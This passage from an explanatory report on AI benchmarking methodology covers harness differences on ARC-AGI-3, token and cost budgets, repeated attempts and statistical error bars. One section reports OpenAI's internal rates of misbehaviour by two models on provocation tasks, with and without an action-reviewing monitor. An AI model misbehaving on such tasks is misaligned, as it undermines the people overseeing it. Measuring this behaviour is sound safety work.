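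For the system it published later that year, DeepMind used a camera view and limited the number of actions within each window of a few seconds. A limit on the average over a whole match would have been too weak, because a program can act slowly for most of the match and much faster in the moments that decide it.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize scored it twice on the same unpublished games, at 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score is from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the visible notes it writes. The higher score is from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and summarizes the older parts of long conversations. OpenAI had already used this summarizing feature, called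 compaction, in its July test of Sol.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning effort settings, maximum for the Standard harness and high for the Provider Adapter. A gap remains when both use the same setting, at 36 points for maximum effort, 45 for high and 80 for low.

Preserved reasoning may not explain most of the adapter's gain. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, against 35.2% with the Standard harness. If that setting switches off private reasoning, there was none to preserve, and most of the 61-point gain must come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history. ARC Prize changed preserved reasoning and compaction together, so its results can't separate their effects. On the runs in which both harnesses solved a game, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was 3.66 times faster.

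ARC Prize uses the scores to answer two questions: how models compare through an identical interface, and how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls that human parity on this measure but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

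OpenAI's launch page says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. According to a footnote, OpenAI used its own harness, with two changed settings that better match real-world use and do not specifically target the benchmark. That is a reasonable defence of the score, but it doesn't justify the page's table, which lists the score beside Standard-harness results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (30.2%). OpenAI itself had argued in July that the Standard harness badly understated what Sol could do.

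The 37 points between Astra's two scores can't be progress over time, because the model, the games and the date were the same, but they can easily look like progress on a chart. By late November, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, without naming the harness for either. Anyone who plots that column by date will repeat the mismatched comparison from Astra's launch. The same table lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, which beats Astra by 10 points if it is a Standard score and trails it by 27 if it is an adapter score.

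### A common harness or the best one for each system

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it wanted its official leaderboard to use a common minimal set-up and no special harness. That way, a company can't raise its model's rank by hiring better harness engineers. Results from the Duke harness supported this policy, because a strategy that nearly solved one game didn't help with another. A high score with a special harness may mostly reflect what its designers knew about the games.

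A common interface can still favor one company. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older kind of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the nominally common software put OpenAI at a disadvantage. A common harness also doesn't fully isolate the model, since a company's service may use its own tools that testers can't see.

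OpenAI argues that each system should be tested with its best harness, because customers don't use a model without its memory. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's models keep their reasoning and summarize long conversations, and the company says it trains them to work that way. Human testers also remembered their earlier thoughts between moves, so in that one respect the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how people took the test.

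Deciding which kinds of help to allow is difficult. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are available to all of a company's customers and were not developed for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He told critics that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but said he can accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

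Chollet's rule seems workable, and it excludes a lot. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Whether the gain came from the model or from Nvidia's software may not matter to a buyer, but it matters to anyone tracking the progress of models. What the rule excludes will also change, because companies build good ideas from harnesses into their models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique outsiders added to a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

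Running both systems under both conditions gives more information than either policy alone. OpenAI did this with Sol and Astra, testing each with and without Auto-review, software that checks an agent's proposed actions and can refuse them. Its internal test measured how often the models misbehaved on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, so lower figures are better.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
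|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Astra's rate is 19.6 points lower than Sol's without the review and 2.5 points lower with it. The review lowered Sol's rate far more because Sol had more bad actions to catch. The left column is more useful for studying the models' own behaviour, and the right column is more useful for a company that always keeps the review on. If we had compared Sol without the review to Astra with it, we would have wrongly attributed the entire 20.2-point difference to the new model.

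On ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but Sol's score with that adapter is missing. If it were about 40%, Astra's lead would be roughly 60 points with the adapter and 55 without, so the choice of harness would hardly affect the comparison. If it were 85%, the lead would shrink to 15 points, and much of Astra's advantage with the Standard harness would probably come from taking better notes. That explanation is plausible because ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes for their precision and described a compact shorthand Astra had devised to track objects and plans.

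The nearest available figure for Sol is the 38.3% that OpenAI measured with its own harness, which points to the larger lead. But that figure comes from the public games, which ARC Prize described as easier than the unpublished ones in its launch paper and as harder in its later testing policy. Under the official harness, Sol did better on the public games, scoring 13.3% against 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

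Scores with the adapter can no longer show much difference between the strongest models, whatever Sol's missing score turns out to be. Astra already scores 99.9% with the adapter, so a later model could gain almost nothing. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which leaves about 37 points to gain.

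## How much the system may spend on each task

Evaluators usually stop a test when the system has used up a set budget of tokens, attempts, hours or dollars. A system can therefore fail a task that it would have solved with a slightly larger budget. Repeating the test with increasing budgets produces a curve of score against budget, and a published score is one point on that curve.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much the token budget per task affects results on its suite of cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% time horizon of the best recent models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

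### How scores rise with the budget

Evaluators can calculate the scores for all smaller budgets from one long run. In a 2026 study led from AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when the model first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of B tokens is the share of runs that succeeded within B tokens.

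In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

score ≈ a + b log₂(B)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about b points. Increasing it from 10 million to 20 million tokens therefore raises the score about as much as increasing it from 1 million to 2 million, but takes ten times as many extra tokens. A score can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten, and on some benchmarks it does so very early.

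McFadyen and colleagues ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with more tokens than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens, upper end) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
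| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two coding benchmarks already had generous budgets. SWE-Bench Pro scores may also be flat because so many of its tasks are broken and can't be solved with any number of tokens. HealthBench is unusual because 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code. Models differ widely within the two large averages, and the FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems.

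A tight token budget cuts off long tasks first, and these matter most for a strong model's time horizon. AISI found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. That number grew roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

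More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They compared a high reasoning setting with a low one or none in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy was the same or lower at the high setting.

This seems to conflict with AISI's results, possibly because the two teams varied different things. For the Claude models, Kapoor and colleagues' high setting allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning limit at 16,000 tokens per reply and varied the total length of the run. Longer runs let a model take more steps, try things out and correct mistakes, which is probably more valuable for agents than thinking longer before each step. The models Kapoor and colleagues tested are also more than a year old.

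### Tokens, attempts, hours and dollars

Token budgets are easy to enforce and unaffected by price changes, but a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Kapoor and colleagues.

Evaluators also differ in which tokens they count. AISI counts everything the model reads and writes. Epoch AI gives each model a million output tokens per run, and four runs per problem, on the set of unsolved problems described in *About FrontierMath* (2026). An agent typically rereads its history at every step, so a run that writes a million tokens may process many millions. A million-token budget is therefore much tighter at AISI than at Epoch AI.

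A limit on the number of attempts doesn't specify how long each one lasts, which could be one reply or three days of work. Wall-clock time matters to anyone waiting for an answer, but it depends on how fast the hosting company's machines produce tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that faster generation lets a model do more reasoning in the same time. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their timings may be unrepresentative, because running hundreds of tests in parallel can exceed the hosts' rate limits.

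Measuring spending in dollars lets an evaluator compare a system with a person, or a large model with a small one, but companies set the prices and change them. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so its position on a chart of score against cost moved a long way even though the model hadn't changed. Rankings can also depend on the unit. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the efficient choices on three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars.

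### Several attempts at the same task

If a system has a probability p of solving a task, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Its chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has a probability p = 0.2 of solving each task per attempt, it can score 20% on a test when the evaluator allows one attempt per task. If the evaluator allows k = 5 attempts and counts any success, the system can score 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, on the same test.

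The higher figure is useful only if there is a way to identify the right answer. Five attempts produce, on average, one right answer and four wrong ones, so picking one at random is still right 20% of the time. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can identify the right answer. Choosing the most common answer is less reliable, because it fails whenever the system gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

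The formula also assumes that p is the same for every task. If a system always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, it scores 20% whether it gets one attempt or five. Evaluators have to measure the gain from repeated attempts because they can't predict it from an average score.

McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers within a run and credited the run if any answer was correct. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points over the first submission, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the test software told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. The 9-point gain still required an outside judge to pick out the correct submission.

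They also compared one long run with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, again counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. Splitting the tokens works when a tenth of them is enough to finish the task. That was true for Humanity's Last Exam from a total of about 219,000 tokens, but for FrontierMath only near 10 million.

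*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with repeated independent attempts. It rates results on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If ten attempts compete against one more of the same kind, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins ten times out of eleven, which is a 400-point lead. An agent that gains less than 400 points from using ten times as many tokens in one run would therefore have done better to make ten separate attempts and keep the best result, provided it could tell which was best.

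### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's test of unsolved math problems shows how much a spending limit can affect a result. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

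They then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that this is not a benchmark score, because the budget, set-up and number of attempts varied from problem to problem. Roughly eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions, but this is only weak evidence of how the number of solutions increases with spending.

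Astra solved problem 74, a question about colouring graphs, in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. With a limit of $100 per attempt, it would have succeeded in two of the six, and with a limit of $200, in four. An evaluator who allowed only $100 might well have concluded that Astra couldn't solve the problem.

Astra's successes were also concentrated on very few problems. It succeeded in 14 of about 200 completed attempts, or 7%. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while all 172 attempts at 56 of the others failed. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance of success, three attempts at each of the 68 conjectures would have solved about 13 of them.

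Measuring spending in money also caused a problem in this test. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could check its remaining budget. When it had actually spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently if the display had been correct. The same caution applies to any curve that an evaluator reads off a single long run.

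Part of each $300 also went to putting proofs into a form the proof checker accepts. Epoch AI mentions an earlier Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly to formalize a known result missing from the Lean library. A model could find a correct argument and use up its $300 before formalizing it.

The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it can't go on the same chart as Astra's 3%.

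### Training compute in exchange for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same score by using more compute to train a system and less on each task, or the other way round. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is an early and clear measurement of how much of one can replace the other. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, on the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a search that looks ahead. Jones could use more compute to train the network or search more positions before each move.

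Jones found that on a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute let him cut the search by a factor of about 15 with no loss of playing strength. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. The result surprised him because he had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

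Whether to spend more on training or inference depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose training costs $1 million and each task then costs $1. At Jones's exchange rate, spending another $9 million on training would reduce the cost per task to about 7 cents, and the developer would recover that money after about 9.6 million tasks. A laboratory that wants to prove one hard theorem should therefore spend on inference, while a company with hundreds of millions of requests should train more.

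The exchange rate between training and inference compute is less certain for language models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Villalobos and Atkinson's hypothesis that doubling training compute makes up for halving inference compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites 2024 experiments by Snell and colleagues in which smaller models with well-allocated inference compute could beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks. It adds that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

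*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes that condition more precise with a mathematical model, in which drawing more candidate answers beats adding training when the scorer that picks among them is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. A developer who plans to draw many answers per task also has a reason to train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model needs less compute to generate each token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes training and inference compute together for that case.

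AISI's results suggest that, for reasoning models, extra tokens can substitute for better training only up to a point. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. Once an old model has levelled off, more tokens in the same harness won't make up for its weaker training. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mainly because they solved more tasks and did so more reliably. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on some benchmarks but not on others.

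### Equal budgets, plateaus and fixed scores

In an invented example, system A solves 40% of the tasks with $1 per task, and system B solves 30%. Each doubling of the budget raises A's score by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 60%, and B's by 10 points, up to a maximum of 80%.

| Budget per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 30% |
| $4 | 50% | 50% |
| $16 | 60% | 70% |
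| $64 | 60% | 80% |

The curves cross at $4, so a comparison at equal budgets favors A below that and B above it. The result of a test at a single budget therefore depends on which budget the evaluator picks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models over the same wide range of budgets, which would show where the curves cross. A single equal budget is still the right test for a buyer who knows what they will spend.

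An evaluator can instead let each system run until more spending stops improving its score. B then wins by 80% to 60%. This suits a safety evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded user could get from a model. However, the plateau can be hard to reach. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, which the study defined as gaining at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. The plateau also depends on how the system uses its budget. Longer runs hardly helped on HealthBench, but splitting the same number of tokens among ten runs raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

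Evaluators can also fix the score and compare the cost of reaching it. A score of 45% costs $2 per task with A and about $2.80 with B. A score of 60% costs $16 with A and $8 with B, and A does not reach 70% at any price. This is the most useful comparison for someone who knows what score they need. On ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% but cost about five times as much. The most expensive model they ran offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one of the nine benchmarks.

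### The price of a completed task

Fixed scores also make it possible to follow prices over time, but the price of a token is a poor guide. What a user pays for results is closer to this:

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model uses 1 million tokens per attempt at $10 per million and succeeds half the time, so a completed task costs $20. Its successor costs $2 per million tokens but uses 5 million per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a completed task costs $12.50. The token price has fallen by 80%, but the cost of a completed task has fallen by only 37.5%. This assumes that the user can spot failures at no cost and try again, which is often optimistic.

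By the same calculation, Astra cost about $10,000 per solution in the Erdős benchmark run, including its failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom remark that this may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. The other four models solved no problems, so they have no cost per solution.

METR has introduced a measure called the expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which an AI system and a human make equal progress on the same improvement. The AI system is better value than the human below that amount and worse value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

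METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let AI models work alone on an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human figure very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. METR also didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so $3,300 is probably out of date as a limit on what AI can do.

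### Whether higher running costs bought the progress

If developers reach longer time horizons by spending more on every task, a chart of horizons exaggerates how useful the systems have become, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. If horizons and the cost per task both triple each year, the cost of AI stays at the same fraction of the cost of human labour. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best systems become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

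Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the idea on METR's data and found little support for it. Redwood divided the average inference cost of a successful run by what a person would cost for the same task. This ratio had not increased across successive leading models, each measured at its own 50% time horizon. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even when Redwood capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

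The ratio leaves out failed runs. At a 50% success rate there is one failure for every success, so the full cost may be about twice as high. That applies to every model at its horizon, so it shouldn't change the trend. A bigger limitation is that METR caps the tokens in its tests, so the data can't include tasks that a model would have solved only at enormous expense. Rising costs would be easiest to see in those tasks.

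AISI's measurements support Redwood Research on this point, at least for software and cybersecurity. If the tokens a task needs grow no faster than the time a person needs, then at constant prices AI is no worse value on long tasks than on short ones. In METR's speedrun trial, however, AI was good value for the first few thousand dollars at most, and people were cheaper after that. The results may differ because a benchmark task ends when the system solves it, whereas each further gain in a heavily optimized program is harder to find than the last.

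## Telling a real difference from noise

Even if two systems take the same test with the same harness and budget, the weaker one can score higher by chance. The tasks are only a sample, and a different sample might have suited the stronger system better. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses methods from other experimental sciences to tell real differences in scores from noise. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it could have included, and estimates how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on the full set.

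### The margin of error

If a system solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A margin of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For the difference between two systems, A and B, the basic formula is:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose system A scores 90% and system B scores 80% on 43 tasks, the number of tasks in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. Their standard errors are 4.6 and 6.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points and the 95% margin is about 15. A's true lead could be as large as 25 points, or B could be ahead by 5. With the same scores on 1,000 tasks, the margin would be about 3 points, so A would almost certainly be better.

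The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 42 correct answers out of 43, it would give an interval of 93% to 102%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for such cases, gives 88% to 99.6%.

### Comparing two systems task by task

This calculation treats A and B as if they had taken separate tests. When they take the same one, a sample with many hard tasks usually lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one system's score from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those paired differences. If b is the share of tasks that only A solves and c is the share that only B solves, then:

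SE(A − B) = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose system A solves 39 of the 43 tasks and system B solves 34, a lead of 11.6 percentage points for A. The margin of error on that lead depends on how many tasks both systems solve.

| Overlap | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes are unrelated | 8 | 3 | 15 points |
| A solves everything B does | 5 | 0 | 10 points |

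In the second case, A's lead is larger than the margin, but it comes entirely from five tasks. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those tasks, and the same system would win all five one time in 16. The evidence is therefore a little weaker than the usual standard of one in 20. When so few tasks separate two systems, this count is safer than the formula.

Readers can't do a paired analysis from two companies' headline scores. They need results for each task, or at least the paired difference and its standard error, which Miller wants evaluators to publish.

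### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas also assume that tasks are independent. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Evaluators can allow for this by adding up the deviations from the average score within each group, or cluster, before squaring them:

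SE = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²)

Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A standard error three times as large means about a ninth as much information, so DROP provides about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would.

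Ignoring clusters can make a chance result look real. In Miller's invented comparison of two models, Dreadnought beats Galleon by 2.7 points on MGSM. An ordinary paired analysis puts that lead at roughly 0.8 to 4.6 points. Accounting for clusters widens the interval, which then runs from a 0.7-point deficit to a 6.1-point lead. Dreadnought also leads by 3.1 points on a coding test with 164 questions, but that lead is within the margin of error too. Galleon's 2.5-point lead on 5,000 mathematics questions is the only one of the three that is hard to attribute to chance, though counting wins would favor Dreadnought.

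METR's time-horizon suite has about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families of similar tasks. METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It repeatedly draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and calculates the time horizon from each resulting sample. The middle 95% of these time horizons form the interval.

### What repeated runs can fix

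Running a system several times on each task reduces the noise from its random choices, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. With K runs per task:

variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_runs/K)/n

V_tasks measures how much the system's true success rate varies from task to task, and V_runs measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. In one of Miller's examples, where success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times halves it. However many runs are added, the reduction can't exceed two-thirds.

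Running each question several times can help a lot on a small test. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, ten runs per question instead of one would reduce the smallest difference an evaluator could expect to detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm. But the evaluator can't treat the results as 1,980 independent answers, because they come from only 198 questions.

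Repeated runs may help less with long agent tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Even if GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each remaining task, unlimited runs would narrow the margin of error for the whole group by only 18%, so adding new tasks would be more useful.

Turning down the model's randomness setting isn't a good way to reduce noise. The model may then always succeed on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions.

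Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. Under the same assumptions, a 10-point difference takes only about 87. Small benchmarks can therefore distinguish systems whose scores are far apart, but can't distinguish most of the top systems on a leaderboard from each other.

### Near the edge of a test

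To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. There are too few tasks that strong models usually fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is much further from the estimate than the lower bound because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, and the suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours to test where it would start to fail.

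METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as completing some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours.

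Tasks had also been scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. A 50% success rate on 14 independent tasks has a margin of error of 26 percentage points. METR's estimates are more precise than that because they also use tasks outside that range. Still, one of the METR paper's authors says in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

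Some differences are clear even when the intervals are wide. The lower end for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, while the upper end for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 7.5 minutes, so the improvement is at least about 40-fold. Between closer models, overlapping intervals are hard to interpret. In January 2026, GPT-5's ran from 117 to 480 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729. METR calculates each interval separately, ignoring that both models took the same tasks. Using the same random draws of tasks for both models, and calculating the ratio of their horizons for each draw, would probably show more clearly which is ahead.

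METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses the shortage. Newsroom America reports that it adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. This should help show where strong models fail, although errors in the estimated task lengths will also affect the results.

### Errors that a confidence interval doesn't cover

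A bootstrap shows how much a result depends on which data happened to be sampled. It can't reveal a mistake in the analysis, because every resample goes through the same faulty calculation. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected such a mistake in how it fitted its curves of success against task length. The old method made the curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The models themselves had not changed, but METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

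Reasonable choices in the analysis can matter even more. When METR left out tasks with public solutions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop came from a handful of optimization tasks, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

Another check showed that a model could get a lower horizon by becoming more reliable on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its failures on those tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve reached 50% success at a longer task length.

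The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. Most of these adjustments lower the 50% horizon while keeping it within the original interval. METR still thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

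### Re-running older systems

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and switched to different testing software. METR (2026) published the old and new results side by side. The values below are in minutes and predate the March correction.

| Model | Original suite (95% interval) | New suite (95% interval) | Change |
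|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's result rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, although the model had not changed. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 16-fold on the original suite and 59-fold on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's result on the original suite with GPT-5's on the new one would give 25-fold, which is wrong for both suites.

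METR also tried to separate the effects of the new software and the new tasks. On the original tasks, the new software lowered Opus 4.5's estimate from 289 to 270 minutes, so the 11% rise must come from the new tasks or from chance. The new software also lowered o3's estimate, from 94 to 78 minutes. The two intervals for o3 overlapped almost completely, but a paired test on the individual tasks showed that o3 had done significantly better with the old software. The intervals were wide mainly because they included the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was irrelevant here because both runs used the same ones.

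Models tested on both versions can link the old series to the new one. Here the changes in score ranged from −57% to +55%, so converting the other scores with a single factor from one re-run model would distort the comparison. Evaluators need to re-run models from across the whole range and use the new results wherever they have them.

METR re-ran 14 of its 33 models. It had tested two of them, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR combined the original values for those three with the new results. The combined series gave a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, the same as the original series. This agreement is reassuring, but it is partly due to the two series sharing their earliest points. Among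 models since 2023, for which METR had results from both suites, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. METR attributes the faster trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

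## Putting systems from different years on one scale

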